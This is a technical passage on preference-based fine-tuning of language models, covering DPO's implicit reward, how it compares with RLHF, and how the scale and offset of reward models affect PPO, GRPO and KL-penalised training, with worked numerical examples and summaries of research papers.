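This changes how training on one response affects the score of another. With a linear head on fixed representations, a training step raises the score of a new response if its hidden representation points in the same direction as $h_c - h_r$. With the implicit reward, the effect is a sum over pairs of tokens, one from each response. Each pair contributes the dot product of two hidden representations times a coefficient that depends on the two tokens. Razin and colleagues prove that this coefficient lies between −2 and 2.

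Suppose that after the same text a model gives "film" and "movie" 40% each and "play" 20%. The coefficient between "film" and itself is 0.56, while the coefficient between "film" and "movie" is −0.44. A step that makes "film" more likely at this point therefore makes "movie" less likely, even though the words mean the same. A linear head computes its score from the representation after the complete response, so a step that raises the score of one wording also raises the other's if their representations are similar.

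### The log-ratio token by token

The log-probability of a response is a sum over its tokens, so the implicit reward is too. Rafailov, Hejna and colleagues (2024), in *From r to Q*, worked out what each token's share means when the policy is optimal. Suppose that raters judge only complete responses, and define the value of an unfinished response as

$$V(x, y_{<k}) = \beta \log \mathbb{E}\left[e^{r(x,y)/\beta}\right]$$

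where the average is over the ways in which the reference model would finish it. This is an average of the rewards still within reach, tilted towards the high ones. Before the first token, the value is $\beta \log Z(x)$. For a complete response, it is the reward itself. The log-ratio of each token is then the change in value that the token brings about:

$$\beta \log \frac{\pi^*(y_k \mid x, y_{<k})}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_k \mid x, y_{<k})} = V(x, y_{\le k}) - V(x, y_{<k})$$

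In reinforcement learning, such a change is called the advantage of an action. The implicit reward is the sum of these changes over a whole response, which equals the final reward minus the value at the start.

Suppose that responses A and B in the example both begin with "Yes" and that C is the single word "No". The value rises from 1.55 before the first token to 1.73 after "Yes", so "Yes" gets 0.18 in both A and B. The rest of A gets 0.27 and the rest of B gets −0.73, which brings the totals to 0.45 and −0.55. After "No" the reward can only be 0, so "No" gets −1.55. The score for "Yes" depends on the rewards of both A and B and on how likely the reference model is to write each, not just on the word itself. A token that the reference model was certain to write would get exactly 0.

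Preference pairs determine at most the differences between responses' total rewards. Moving reward from one token to the next doesn't change a response's total, so we can't tell from the pairs which words the raters liked. Rafailov and colleagues prove that any assignment of rewards to tokens has an equivalent in log-ratio form with the same preference probabilities and optimal policy, though it may divide the reward among the tokens differently.

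They did find signs that the division can be sensible in practice. They trained a 2.8-billion-parameter model to summarise Reddit posts, then changed two details in a correct summary of a post about a job offer: the salary went from 38,000 to 250,000 and the job from entry-level to management. The log-ratios fell at the changed words and stayed about the same elsewhere, although the training labels had compared only complete summaries. They describe this as a qualitative observation and call for larger studies.

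### What the equivalence theorem needs

Two rewards are equivalent if they differ only by an offset that depends only on the prompt. Equivalent rewards give the same preference probabilities and the same optimal policy. Rafailov and colleagues prove that every class of equivalent rewards contains exactly one reward of the form $\beta \log (\pi / \pi_{\mathrm{ref}})$ for some policy $\pi$. They assume that $\beta$ is above zero and that the reference model gives every response a probability above zero.

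Subtracting $\beta \log Z(x)$ from any reward in a class gives the special member of that class. Rewards of 2, 1 and 0 become 0.45, −0.55 and −1.55, and so do rewards of 102, 101 and 100. Each class has only one such member. If two of them differed by an offset, one policy's probabilities would be a constant multiple of the other's. Both sets of probabilities add up to one, so the constant must be 1 and the offset 0.

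Both stated conditions are mild. Softmax never produces an exact zero, and a response with zero probability under the reference model also has zero probability under the optimal policy, whatever its reward. But the theorem only establishes that a suitable policy exists. For DPO to find the policy that is optimal for the true reward, the Bradley–Terry model must hold, the network must be able to represent that policy, and the data must include enough comparisons of the right kind.

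One condition is that the comparisons link all the responses. If raters compare only A with B, the loss sets the ratio of A's probability to B's at 4.53 but doesn't constrain C's probability. A policy that gives C 90%, A 8.2% and B 1.8% therefore has the same loss as the optimal policy. The comparisons wouldn't determine a scalar reward model's score for C either. In RLHF, however, the KL penalty applies to every response the policy writes, and for this policy it would be 1.15 nats.

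The theorem also describes the policy that training should end with, but it gives little indication of how close a given algorithm gets. In 2023, Rafailov and colleagues trained GPT-2 Large to continue film reviews positively, with a sentiment classifier as the true reward. Across 22 runs, DPO earned more reward at every KL divergence than proximal policy optimisation (PPO), the usual reinforcement-learning algorithm for RLHF, even when PPO could use the true reward directly. Two algorithms that had reached the same optimum would have tied, so the result is stronger evidence about that use of PPO than about the two kinds of reward.

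### Does the derivation assume a good reference model?

Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional Equivalence of DPO and RLHF*, argue that the derivation hides an assumption. They begin by rearranging the formula for the optimal policy:

$$\log \frac{\pi^*(y_c \mid x)}{\pi^*(y_r \mid x)} = \log \frac{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_c \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_r \mid x)} + \frac{r(x,y_c) - r(x,y_r)}{\beta}$$

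They then point out that the left side can be negative even when people prefer the chosen response. Suppose the reference model gives the chosen response a probability of 1% and the rejected one 20%, and the reward difference and beta are both 1. The log-ratio between the two responses is −3.0 under the reference model and −2.0 under the optimal policy, so the optimal policy is still about seven times as likely to write the rejected response. Both steps are correct.

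Their next premise is that DPO can substitute the policy for the reward only if the optimal policy favours the chosen response. This doesn't follow, because the Bradley–Terry model depends on the reward difference. Here that difference is the move from −3.0 to −2.0, and any increase of 1.0 gives the same preference probability, 73%. In an appendix, Yang and colleagues accept that the substitution holds whichever response the optimal policy favours, but say the assumption is necessary for a different claim, that DPO and RLHF pursue equivalent objectives.

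Their reason is that the DPO loss always falls as the policy favours the chosen response more, so its minimum lies at an infinite log-ratio, while the RLHF optimum is finite. This is true for a pair whose labels all agree. But it is also true when the reference model favours the chosen response, so it can't explain why the equivalence should depend on the reference model. A scalar reward model fitted to the same labels has the same problem, since its margin also grows without limit.

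As with a scalar reward model, the loss is no longer minimised at an infinite margin when raters disagree at the rate that the Bradley–Terry model predicts. Gopalan, Ray Chowdhury and Banerjee (2025), in *Why DPO is a Misspecified Estimator and How to Fix It*, write the loss with both labels in their true proportions. In the example, 73% of the labels favour one response, so the loss is lowest at an implicit margin of 1. The policy's log-ratio is then −2.0, the same as under RLHF. With a flexible enough policy and enough data, DPO and RLHF therefore agree even when the reference model is badly wrong, and the "only if" half of Yang and colleagues' theorem fails.

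Neither method guarantees that a model trained on a pair will be more likely to write the chosen response than the rejected one. Liu, Liu and Cohan (2024), in *Understanding Reference Policies in Direct Preference Optimization*, trained a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model with a beta of 0.1. On held-out pairs, the implicit reward was higher for the chosen response 71.8% of the time, but the model gave that response the higher probability only 49.5% of the time, up from 43.5% before training.

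Yang and colleagues estimate that for Llama-3-8B-Instruct, also at a beta of 0.1, the optimal policy would still favour the rejected response in 45.5% of pairs. The reference model's log-ratios had a standard deviation of 47 nats, though much of this spread may reflect differences in length. The reward term that should correct them averaged only 0.20 nats, which at this beta corresponds to a reward difference of 0.02 and a preference probability of 50.5%. The rewards were therefore probably not on a log-odds scale, but even a reward difference of 1 would add only 10 nats and leave many pairs in the wrong order.

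They also argue that DPO gets stuck in such cases because its gradients are weak. The gradient weight starts at 0.5 for every pair, however wrong the reference model is, but it shrinks as the implicit margin grows. Closing a gap of 47 nats at a beta of 0.1 takes an implicit margin of 4.7, and by then the weight is only 0.009. Training slows down because the model already predicts the label with 99% confidence, even though the chosen response has only just become as likely as the rejected one.

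In another experiment, Yang and colleagues damaged the reference model by fine-tuning it on rejected responses from 20% to 40% of the data. Starting from these models, DPO reached length-corrected win rates of 15% to 17% on AlpacaEval 2, a benchmark on which another language model judges the answers. Their method, which adds a margin to the loss for each pair, reached 24% to 28%. A poor reference model hurts DPO, and a larger margin can help. But they did not run RLHF from the same damaged models, and RLHF's KL penalty would also have pulled the policy towards those models' faults.

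### When the network cannot represent the optimal policy

The derivation treats the policy as a table with a free probability for every response. A real network has far fewer parameters than there are responses, so changing one probability changes many others, and the network may be unable to represent the optimal policy. Gopalan and colleagues call DPO misspecified in this case. They prove that it then learns the representable implicit reward whose predicted preferences are closest to the true ones, again with more weight on pairs that appear more often in the data.

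This can go badly wrong. In one constructed case, three responses have true rewards of 2, 3 and 1, so the second is the best. The reference model gives each response a probability of one third. The policy has a single parameter $\theta$, and its probabilities for the three responses are proportional to $e^{\theta}$, $e^{-\theta}$ and 1, so it can raise the probability of the first response only by lowering that of the second.

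Suppose nearly all comparisons are between the first and third responses, and beta is 1. Raters prefer the first 73% of the time, so DPO sets $\theta$ close to 1. The policy's probabilities become 0.67, 0.09 and 0.24, which makes the best response the least likely and lowers the average reward from 2.00 to 1.85. RLHF with the correct reward would set $\theta$ close to −1, which gives the best response 0.67 and raises the average reward to 2.42. If most comparisons were between the first and second responses instead, DPO would also move in the right direction. The failure comes from the limited policy together with the choice of pairs, and it can happen without labelling errors or a shortage of data.

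A large language model is much less constrained than this. It can fit most pairs in a typical dataset, so the limits probably matter more for responses outside it. The proofs also assume a large beta, which keeps the policy near the reference model.

Gopalan and colleagues propose a remedy called AuxDPO, which adds an adjustable number to the implicit reward of each training response. A penalty steers these numbers towards the part of the reward that the policy can't express near its starting point. They trained Llama-3.1-8B on general preference data and tested it on MMLU-Pro, a set of difficult multiple-choice questions. Accuracy rose from 25.4% to 27.1% with DPO and to 39.3% with AuxDPO. The gain is consistent with their theory, but the added numbers can also fit noise in the labels. Gopalan and colleagues compared AuxDPO only with other direct methods.

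RLHF avoids the error in the three-response case only because its reward model can give each response its own score. In *Understanding the Performance Gap in Preference Learning*, Shi, Zhou and colleagues (2025) analyse cases where the reward model, the policy or both are too limited. They assume unlimited data and perfect optimisation, and judge each final policy by its average true reward minus the KL penalty.

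| Can the reward model represent the true reward? | Can the network represent the optimal policy? | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | Both methods reach the optimum |
| Yes | No | RLHF finds the best available policy; DPO can do worse |
| No | Yes | DPO reaches the optimum; RLHF can do worse |
| No | No, and both can represent the same rewards | Both methods give the same result |
| No | No, and one can represent more rewards than the other | Either can win |

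RLHF outperforms DPO when only the policy model is limited, meaning it cannot represent the optimal policy, because RLHF first learns the correct reward and then searches for the best policy the model can represent. If instead only the reward model is limited and cannot represent the true reward, its errors carry over into the RLHF policy. DPO avoids those errors because it has no separate reward model. This second case could arise in a setup like InstructGPT's, where the reward model was far smaller than the largest policy.

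If a scalar reward model and DPO's implicit reward can represent the same set of rewards, they fit the same reward to the preference pairs, and DPO's policy is already optimal for that reward. Swamy and colleagues proved a version of this earlier. Shi and colleagues add that online DPO, which collects new comparisons between responses from the current policy, can beat both RLHF and standard DPO in this case. When only the policy is limited in what it can represent, online DPO can't always close the gap with RLHF.

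Shi and colleagues tested these predictions with GPT-2 Large, using another model's harmlessness score as the true reward. They limited the policy by freezing the first half of its layers, and the reward model by training only its head and last block. RLHF and online DPO ranked as predicted when only the policy or only the reward model was limited. When both were limited, a gap remained between the two methods, which they attribute to a reward model that was too weak.

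### When data are limited

Even if a policy and a scalar reward model can both represent the right answer, the policy may need more comparisons to learn it. The token-by-token formula suggests that this is because the policy has to adjust the probability of its first token according to every possible continuation and how likely the reference model is to write it. A scalar reward model only has to score complete responses.

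Shi and colleagues prove this for responses of two tokens. The first token has $d$ features, but only $k$ of them affect the true reward. In the optimal policy, the first token's probability also reflects the average over possible second tokens, which can make it depend on all $d$ features. They show that with $n$ comparisons, the reward model's error can shrink to around $\sqrt{k \log d / n}$, while the policy's error is at least of order $d/n$.

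With 1,000 features, 5 of which matter, and 1,000 comparisons, these expressions come to about 0.19 and 1. Both omit constants, so only the rough comparison is meaningful. The first expression also shrinks more slowly, so the second becomes smaller beyond around 29,000 comparisons. A more exhaustive search for the relevant features reduces the reward model's error to around $k \log d / n$, which is smaller than $d/n$ at any sample size. Either way, the reward model's advantage depends on a fitting method that looks for a reward with few relevant features, which the standard pairwise loss does not explicitly do.

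Shi and colleagues also compared the two rewards under ordinary training. Using GPT-2 Large and 1,000 to 9,000 pairs labelled for safety or overall quality, they fitted either a linear head or a DPO policy. With both kinds of label, the scalar reward model ranked responses better when data were scarce. This agrees with the theory, but the experiment used only one small model, and the advantage could also come from differences between the two gradients.

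## What sets the scale of a scalar reward model

Suppose that two teams fit reward models to the same preference pairs. For one prompt, the first model scores three responses 2, 1 and 0, and the second scores them 46, 43 and 40. The order is the same, but the second model's scores start 40 higher and lie three times as far apart:

$$r_2(x,y) = 3\, r_1(x,y) + 40$$

The pairwise loss doesn't determine the offset of a reward model, because adding the same constant to every reward leaves the loss unchanged. It determines the scale of the rewards only if the data record how often raters disagree, which most preference datasets don't.

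### An offset for every prompt

The loss depends only on the margin between scores for the same prompt, so adding a constant to all of a prompt's scores leaves the loss unchanged, and the constant can differ between prompts. Wu, Zhu and colleagues (2023), in *Pairwise Proximal Policy Optimization*, point out that the same is true of the Plackett–Luce loss for ranked lists. Training pushes the two scores in a pair equally in opposite directions, so it exerts no net push on their average.

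The offsets therefore come from the network's starting weights and from side effects of training, because an update that widens one margin also shifts the scores of other texts. So scores for different prompts, such as the earlier poem and proof, are not comparable.

Two policies' average scores on the same set of prompts are comparable, because both averages contain the same offsets. But a rule such as "keep every response that scores above 3" is not safe, because a poor response may pass if its prompt has a high offset.

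### The unit of reward

Multiplying every score by 3 changes the loss because it triples the margins, which changes the predicted probabilities. Suppose raters choose A over B 73% of the time. The table gives the average loss over their choices for several margins.

| Margin of A over B | Predicted probability that A wins | Average loss |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 0.693 |
| 0.5 | 62% | 0.609 |
| 1 | 73% | 0.582 |
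| 2 | 88% | 0.665 |
| 3 | 95% | 0.855 |

The loss is lowest at a margin of 1, where the predicted preference rate matches the raters' choices. Tripling this margin gives a higher average loss than scoring A and B equally, because the 27% of choices that contradict the model's preference then incur a much larger loss.

In principle, the unit of reward is one unit of log-odds, but how much quality that unit represents depends on how noisy the judgements are. *Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences* (2026) derives the Bradley–Terry model as a special case of a model with uncertain rewards, in which the preference probability is $\sigma(\mu/s)$. Here $\mu$ is the average difference in quality and $s$ is the scale of the noise. If $\mu = 2$, raters prefer the better response 88% of the time when $s = 1$ and 73% when $s = 2$. A standard reward model has no separate $s$, so it learns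 a margin of 2 in the first case and 1 in the second.

Noise also varies between kinds of prompt. *Supervised Fine-Tuning as Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) notes that some prompts are intrinsically harder to judge, and likens fitting one Bradley–Terry model across all prompts to using one rating system for chess, Go and poker. A margin of 1 always means 73% agreement, but it represents a larger difference in quality on prompts that are harder to judge.

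The standard model converts reward differences to log-odds of preference at the same rate for every pair. *Adaptive Preference Scaling for Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback* (2024) argues that this may leave too small a reward difference between responses that should be far apart. Its loss gives each pair its own scaling factor during reward model training. Policy training uses the reward without those factors, so reward differences are no longer log-odds.

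### Why scores keep growing

A dataset can show a 73 to 27 split between raters on a pair only if several raters label that pair, and usually only one does. The observed split is then 100 to 0, and no finite margin minimises the loss. Once a model ranks every training pair correctly, multiplying all its scores by any number above 1 lowers the loss on every pair.

Noisy labels limit the margins only if the network can't distinguish the pairs whose labels go against the trend. For example, raters might choose the more detailed response in 73 of 100 similar pairs. A model that represents only the level of detail has to use the same margin for all 100 pairs, and the loss is lowest when that margin is about 1. A large network can also fit the other 27 labels by using incidental features of those pairs, such as a typo or an unusual phrase. Its training loss then approaches zero and its margins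 can grow without limit. Its margin on a new pair may depend more on how long it was trained than on how much raters would agree.

Growth slows as the margin widens, because the gradient weight shrinks. If each training step widened a margin by exactly its gradient weight, the margin would take about 3 steps to reach 1, about 20 to reach 3 and about 150 to reach 5. Real steps also depend on the learning rate and the network, but this pattern explains why the final size depends on when training stops. The most common practice, according to Lambert's *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, is to train for one pass through the data. This is done to prevent overfitting, but it also limits growth. Weight decay limits growth too, by pulling all the weights slightly towards zero at each step, and the margins stop growing once this pull balances the gradient.

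Hong, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Robustness of Reward Models for Language Model Alignment*, investigated which part of the network grows. They left out the head's constant and wrote the score as a product of three factors:

$$r(x,y) = \lVert w \rVert \, \lVert h(x,y) \rVert \cos\psi$$

The reward is the product of the norm of the head's weight vector, the norm of the hidden representation, and the cosine of the angle $\psi$ between them. A common recipe initialises the head's weights at random so that their norm is about 1. Hong and colleagues found that the norm was still close to 1 after training, across two model families and four random seeds. They attribute this to the head's small gradient, which is small early in training because the hidden representations of the chosen and rejected responses are close together, and later because the gradient weight is low.

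The growth therefore has to come from the hidden representations. In two 3-billion-parameter models, the average distance between the chosen and rejected representations rose steadily during training. The distances also became more spread out, with a growing tail of very large ones. The starting size of the head also affects the scale of the scores. With the same representations, a head with a length of 10 would produce scores ten times as large as a head with a length of 1.

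Hong and colleagues consider this spread in the lengths of representations the main cause of over-optimisation, by which they mean that a reward model gets better on its training data while stagnating or getting worse on new prompts and responses. Most people would call this overfitting.

### Which uses depend on the size

Best-of-n sampling generates several responses and keeps the one with the highest score. Only the order of the scores matters, so adding a constant to all of them, or multiplying them all by a positive constant, doesn't change which response is kept.

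In KL-penalised training, the size has a large effect. Multiplying the reward by 3 turns the objective into

$$\mathbb{E}\big[3r\big] - \beta\,\mathrm{KL} = 3\left(\mathbb{E}\big[r\big] - \frac{\beta}{3}\,\mathrm{KL}\right)$$

so it has the same optimal policy as the original reward with beta divided by 3.

In the earlier three-response example, where beta was 1, the optimal policy gave the best response a probability of 78% and was 0.19 nats from the reference model. Tripling all the rewards raises these figures to 97% and 0.57 nats, even though the ranking and beta stay the same. A team that copies a beta from a paper but uses a reward model with larger scores is therefore applying a weaker penalty, relative to the rewards, than the one in the paper.

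The remaining factor of 3 in the formula multiplies the whole gradient. With plain gradient steps, this has the same effect as a higher learning rate. Common optimisers such as Adam rescale their steps, which largely removes this effect but not the change in the balance between reward and penalty.

### Offsets in PPO

An offset doesn't change the optimal policy, but it can change the path that training takes. PPO trains a second network to predict the average reward. It subtracts this prediction from a response's reward to get the advantage, then makes the response more likely if the advantage is positive and less likely if it is negative.

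Suppose the policy writes two responses with rewards of 1 and −1, and PPO's value network, which predicts the reward, starts by predicting 0. The advantages are 1 and −1, so PPO makes the first response more likely and the second less likely. An equivalent reward model that adds 5 to every reward would score them 6 and 4. If the prediction still starts at 0, both advantages are positive and PPO's updates push up the probability of both responses. This stops once the prediction has risen to 5, but by then the policy has received different updates. Wu and colleagues prove that DPO is invariant to such offsets, and that PPO is not when the value network has the same starting weights in both runs.

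The theorem defines invariance strictly, as identical updates for a fixed set of prompts and responses. It therefore doesn't show that PPO ends up at a worse policy. In the basic policy gradient, an offset's contribution averages to zero over all the responses the policy might write, because their probabilities can't all rise together. With only a few samples per prompt, the offset adds noise. PPO also limits the size of each update, and does so differently for positive and negative advantages, so the offset's effect may not cancel exactly.

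The alternative that Wu and colleagues propose, P3O, samples two responses to each prompt and uses the difference between their rewards. Leaving out the limits on update size, its gradient is

$$\frac{1}{2}\,\mathbb{E}_{y_1, y_2 \sim \pi}\Big[\big(r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2)\big)\,\nabla \log \frac{\pi(y_1 \mid x)}{\pi(y_2 \mid x)}\Big]$$

The offset cancels in P3O, so it doesn't need to predict an average. On prompts about helpfulness and harmlessness, GPT-4 judged P3O's responses better than PPO's 57% of the time. P3O also reached a higher reward for the same KL divergence. But P3O also differs from PPO in updating whole responses instead of single tokens and in having no second network, so the experiment can't show how much of the gain came from cancelling the offset.

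### Centring and dividing by the standard deviation

The simplest way to correct the offset is to subtract an average. Subtracting each prompt's own average removes the differences between prompts, but it requires several responses per prompt. A single constant, like the one Ouyang and colleagues used, leaves those differences in place.

Developers set the scale of the rewards by dividing the scores by their standard deviation. *Failure Modes of Maximum Entropy RLHF* (2025) describes normalising rewards for stability as part of the usual pipeline. If the raw scores have a standard deviation of 4, training on the normalised reward with a beta of 0.1 leads to the same optimal policy as training on the raw reward with a beta of 0.4. Normalising makes betas more comparable between reward models, but the rewards are no longer in units of log-odds.

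The scale also depends on which scores are used to compute the standard deviation. Suppose that responses to the same prompt have a standard deviation of 1, while the arbitrary offsets between prompts have a standard deviation of 4. The standard deviation of all the scores is then $\sqrt{17}$, or about 4.1. Dividing by it reduces the standard deviation within each prompt to about 0.24, although the differences within prompts are the only ones that the preference data support. The KL penalty is then about four times as strong, relative to the reward, as it would be if developers had first centred the scores for each prompt.

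Group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), a more recent alternative to PPO, samples a group of responses to each prompt, subtracts the group's mean reward from each reward and divides by the group's standard deviation. This removes both the prompt's offset and the reward model's scale. But rewards of 2.02 and 2.00 then produce the same advantages as rewards of 5 and 0, so a difference that may be noise counts as much as a clear one. Yamashita and colleagues note that the reward provides no signal when all the rewards in a group are identical.

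### Bounded transformations

Division keeps the reward linear, so an increase from 5 to 6 counts as much as one from 0 to 1. *Transforming and Combining Rewards for Aligning Large Language Models* (2024) argues that this misses diminishing returns, since a response that is already very good has little left to gain. It replaces the reward with

$$\log \sigma\big(r(x,y) - r(x,y_0)\big)$$

where $y_0$ is a reference response to the same prompt. Under the Bradley–Terry model, this is the logarithm of the probability that the response beats $y_0$. It can never exceed 0. An increase from 0 to 1 above the reference response adds 0.38 to the transformed reward, while an increase from 5 to 6 adds only 0.004. Far below the reference response, the curve is almost a straight line, so training still has a strong reason to improve bad responses.

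The reference response is essential because a non-linear transformation makes the offset matter. Without it, an offset of 5 would move the rewards of two responses from 0 and 1 to 5 and 6, and shrink the difference between their transformed rewards from 0.38 to 0.004. Training would then nearly ignore prompts that happen to have large offsets. The rewards also need to be roughly the right size, because scores that are too large reach the flat part of the curve too early. The transformation preserves the order of the responses to a prompt, so it has no effect on best-of-n sampling with a single reward.

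### A penalty on the batch average

Hong and colleagues instead changed how they trained the reward model. Batch-wise sum-to-zero regularisation (BSR) adds a penalty to the pairwise loss for each batch of $N$ pairs:

$$\lambda \left(\frac{1}{2N} \sum_{i=1}^{N} \big[r(x_i, y_{c,i}) + r(x_i, y_{r,i})\big]\right)^2$$

The large brackets contain the average of all the scores in the batch, and $\lambda$ sets the strength of the penalty. Hong and colleagues say the penalty pulls extreme scores towards zero, and they give a gradient proportional to each response's own score, but that gradient doesn't match the formula. The penalty pushes every score in the batch equally, in proportion to the batch average, and a batch with scores of 10 and −10 incurs no penalty. Averaged over many random batches, the penalty equals the squared overall average plus a small amount for variation between the midpoints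 of pairs. It therefore acts directly on the offsets and only indirectly on the margins.

Even so, it made representations vary less in length and kept their range similar on new prompts and responses. To test ranking, Hong and colleagues trained reward models on 51,200 pairs labelled by a gold reward model and compared their rankings with the gold model's. They measured agreement with Kendall's tau, which is 1 for identical orders and 0 for unrelated ones. The table shows results for a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model.

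| Training loss | New prompts | New prompts and new response generators |
|---|---|---|
| Pairwise logistic | 0.705 | 0.587 |
| With BSR | 0.720 | 0.611 |
| Hinge | 0.698 | 0.569 |
| Extra terms that widen the margin | 0.686 | 0.556 |
| Pair's scores divided by their joint length | 0.661 | 0.528 |

For the three other models with reported results, BSR also did best in the hardest test, which used new prompts and new generators, but it beat the logistic loss there by only 0.001 to 0.022. The extra margin terms did poorly, which fits the view that excessive growth is harmful. However, the hinge loss, which stops increasing a margin once it is large enough, helped some models and hurt others. Removing the length of the representation altogether, as in the last row, gave the worst results, so length seems to carry useful information about quality.

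They then used BSR with an 8-billion-parameter model and a stronger dataset. On RM-Bench, a test with easy, normal and hard pairs, increasing $\lambda$ from 0.0001 to 0.01 raised accuracy on hard pairs from 47.9% to 55.7% and lowered it on easy pairs from 87.4% to 81.9%. Overall accuracy stayed at 70%. Hong and colleagues consider this worthwhile because earlier research had found that accuracy on hard pairs best predicted the quality of the resulting policy.

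A 1.5-billion-parameter policy trained with one of these reward models reached a length-corrected win rate of 9.0% on AlpacaEval 2, against 8.4% with a standard reward model, and its responses were 39% shorter. But the standard reward model was another team's published checkpoint, so other details of its training may have contributed to both differences.

### Low reward variance slows policy training

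Rewards can have the right overall scale and still give the policy little to learn from. *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (Razin, Wang and colleagues, 2025) studies the variance of the reward over responses that the current policy writes to one prompt. This variance is half the average squared difference between the rewards of two such responses, so it depends on how far apart the rewards are, whereas accuracy depends on their order.

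Suppose a policy writes only two responses, the first with probability $p$. The gradient of the average reward with respect to the log-odds of writing the first response is

$$p(1-p)(r_1 - r_2)$$

and the reward variance is $p(1-p)(r_1 - r_2)^2$. With $p = 0.5$ and a reward difference of 2, the gradient is 0.5. It falls to 0.005 if the difference is only 0.02, although the ranking is just as accurate. It also falls, to 0.002, if the difference is 2 but the policy writes the better response only once in a thousand attempts.

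Razin and colleagues prove a general version for language models. The training time needed to raise the average reward by a fixed amount is at least of order $V^{-1/3}$, where $V$ is the average reward variance at the start. Shrinking all reward differences tenfold cuts the variance a hundredfold and raises this lower bound by a factor of 4.6. The bound applies to the gold reward as well as the learned one. They show that low variance keeps both the initial gradient and its rate of change small, so the gradient cannot grow quickly.

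Multiplying all the rewards by a constant greater than 1 increases their variance, but it also weakens the KL penalty relative to the reward. Normalising the rewards doesn't guarantee enough variance either, because the overall spread may come from responses that the policy never produces. For example, a reward model might score the policy's usual responses 1.00, 1.01 and 1.02, and a nonsensical response −5. The policy would then learn slowly, even if the reward model ranked every response correctly and its scores had a typical standard deviation overall.

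To test this, Razin and colleagues trained five reward models on pairs labelled by a gold reward model. The models differed in the share of prompts whose pairs came from the policy, a 2.8-billion-parameter Pythia model; the rest came from a standard dataset. They made a sixth reward model by compressing the differences between gold rewards while preserving their order. They normalised all the rewards to the same scale. The table shows three of the five trained models, the gold reward and its compressed version.

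| Reward model | Reward variance | Accuracy on the policy's responses | Accuracy on the dataset's responses |
|---|---|---|---|
| All pairs from the policy | 0.630 | 66.0% | 63.0% |
| Half from the policy | 0.555 | 64.0% | 75.8% |
| None from the policy | 0.314 | 58.7% | 76.2% |
| Gold reward | 0.256 | 100% | 100% |
| Gold reward, compressed | 0.111 | 100% | 100% |

The compressed reward ranked every pair correctly, but training on it raised the gold reward much more slowly than training on less accurate models did. For the first couple of epochs, training on a learned reward raised the gold reward faster than training on the gold reward itself. After one epoch, the increase in gold reward had a correlation of 0.83 with reward variance and −0.28 with accuracy on the policy's own responses. Its correlation with the average of variance and accuracy was the highest, at 0.94.

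These correlations come from only a handful of reward models. The compressed model was designed to have perfect accuracy and low variance, so including it makes accuracy look worse than it otherwise might. Accuracy matters more later in training, when errors in a learned reward can stall or reverse the gains. More accurate models also generally reached the same gold reward at a lower KL divergence.

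Because reward variance depends on which responses a policy generates, the best reward model can differ from one policy to another. Razin and colleagues confirmed this with four public reward models and several policies from the Pythia and Llama families. RM-Gemma-2B had the highest reward variance for every policy and produced the largest increases in its own reward, but it was inaccurate, so these increases did not carry over to the gold reward.

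## What sets the scale of an implicit reward

Adding 40 to all of a scalar reward model's scores for a prompt doesn't change the pairwise loss. An implicit reward has a fixed offset because it is computed from the probabilities of two language models, and each model's probabilities must add up to one. Its size depends on beta and on how far training has moved the response's log-probability, which tends to move further for longer responses.

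### Why the offset is fixed

Rearranging the definition of the implicit reward gives $\pi = \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}\, e^{\hat r/\beta}$. Summing both sides over all responses to a prompt gives

$$\sum_y \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)\, e^{\hat r(x,y)/\beta} = 1$$

In the DPO paper, Rafailov and colleagues used this condition to identify which of the many equivalent rewards the log-ratio formula selects. Adding a nonzero constant to every reward would violate it. In the three-response example with a beta of 1, the sum is 4.71 for the scalar rewards and exactly 1 for the implicit rewards.

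A score of zero therefore means that the response is as probable as it was under the reference model, but it doesn't indicate how good the response is. If all the responses to a prompt are equally good, the optimal policy is the reference model and every implicit reward is 0, whether the responses are all excellent or all useless. *Exploratory Preference Optimization* (2024) shows that the implicit reward also leaves out a value that depends on the prompt, so a higher score for a poem than for a proof written for a different prompt doesn't show that the poem is better.

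### Averages and limits

The average implicit reward depends on which model writes the responses. For responses from the reference model, it is

$$\mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}}\big[\hat r(x,y)\big] = -\beta\, \mathrm{KL}(\pi_{\mathrm{ref}} \,\|\, \pi)$$

which is never positive. This is the forward KL divergence, with the two models in the opposite order from the RLHF penalty. For responses from the policy, the average is

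$$\mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}\big[\hat r(x,y)\big] = \beta\, \mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}})$$

which is never negative. This is the reverse KL divergence, and the whole expression equals the RLHF penalty. If the average implicit reward of a policy's own responses rises during training, this shows only that the policy has moved away from the reference model, not that the responses have improved.

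Individual scores have an upper limit. No response can have a probability above one, so

$$\hat r(x,y) \le \beta \log \frac{1}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)}$$

The implicit reward has no lower limit, because training can push a response's probability arbitrarily close to zero. The table shows the optimal policy's implicit rewards in the three-response example at two values of beta.

| Response | Reference probability | Reward at beta 1 | Upper limit at beta 1 | Reward at beta 0.1 | Upper limit at beta 0.1 |
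|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.5 | 0.45 | 0.69 | 0.07 | 0.07 |
| B | 0.3 | −0.55 | 1.20 | −0.93 | 0.12 |
| C | 0.2 | −1.55 | 1.61 | −1.93 | 0.16 |

At a beta of 0.1, the optimal policy gives A a probability of 99.997%, so A's score has practically reached its limit. The margins are still 1 and 2, so the scores of B and C must be far below zero. The average reward is −0.63 for responses from the reference model and 0.07 for responses from the policy.

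The upper limit matters most for short answers. Suppose the reference model answers "Yes" 98% of the time and "No" 2% of the time, and fitting the preference data requires a margin of 1 in favour of "Yes". At a beta of 0.1, the reward for "Yes" can't exceed 0.002. Nearly all of the margin has to come from a negative reward for "No", whose probability falls to about one in a million.

Longer responses can have higher implicit rewards because the reference model usually gives them lower probabilities. At a beta of 0.1, a 200-token response with a reference log-probability of −102 nats could score up to 10.2. But high scores must be rare among the responses that the reference model writes. At the same beta, a reward above 1 means that the policy is more than 22,000 times as likely as the reference model to produce the response. The policy's probabilities can't add up to more than one, so such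 responses make up less than 1 in 22,000 of the reference model's output.

### How beta changes the size

A 73% preference corresponds to a margin of 1 for either kind of reward. A linear head can output that margin directly, but an implicit reward produces it only if the log-ratios of the two responses differ by $1/\beta$ nats.

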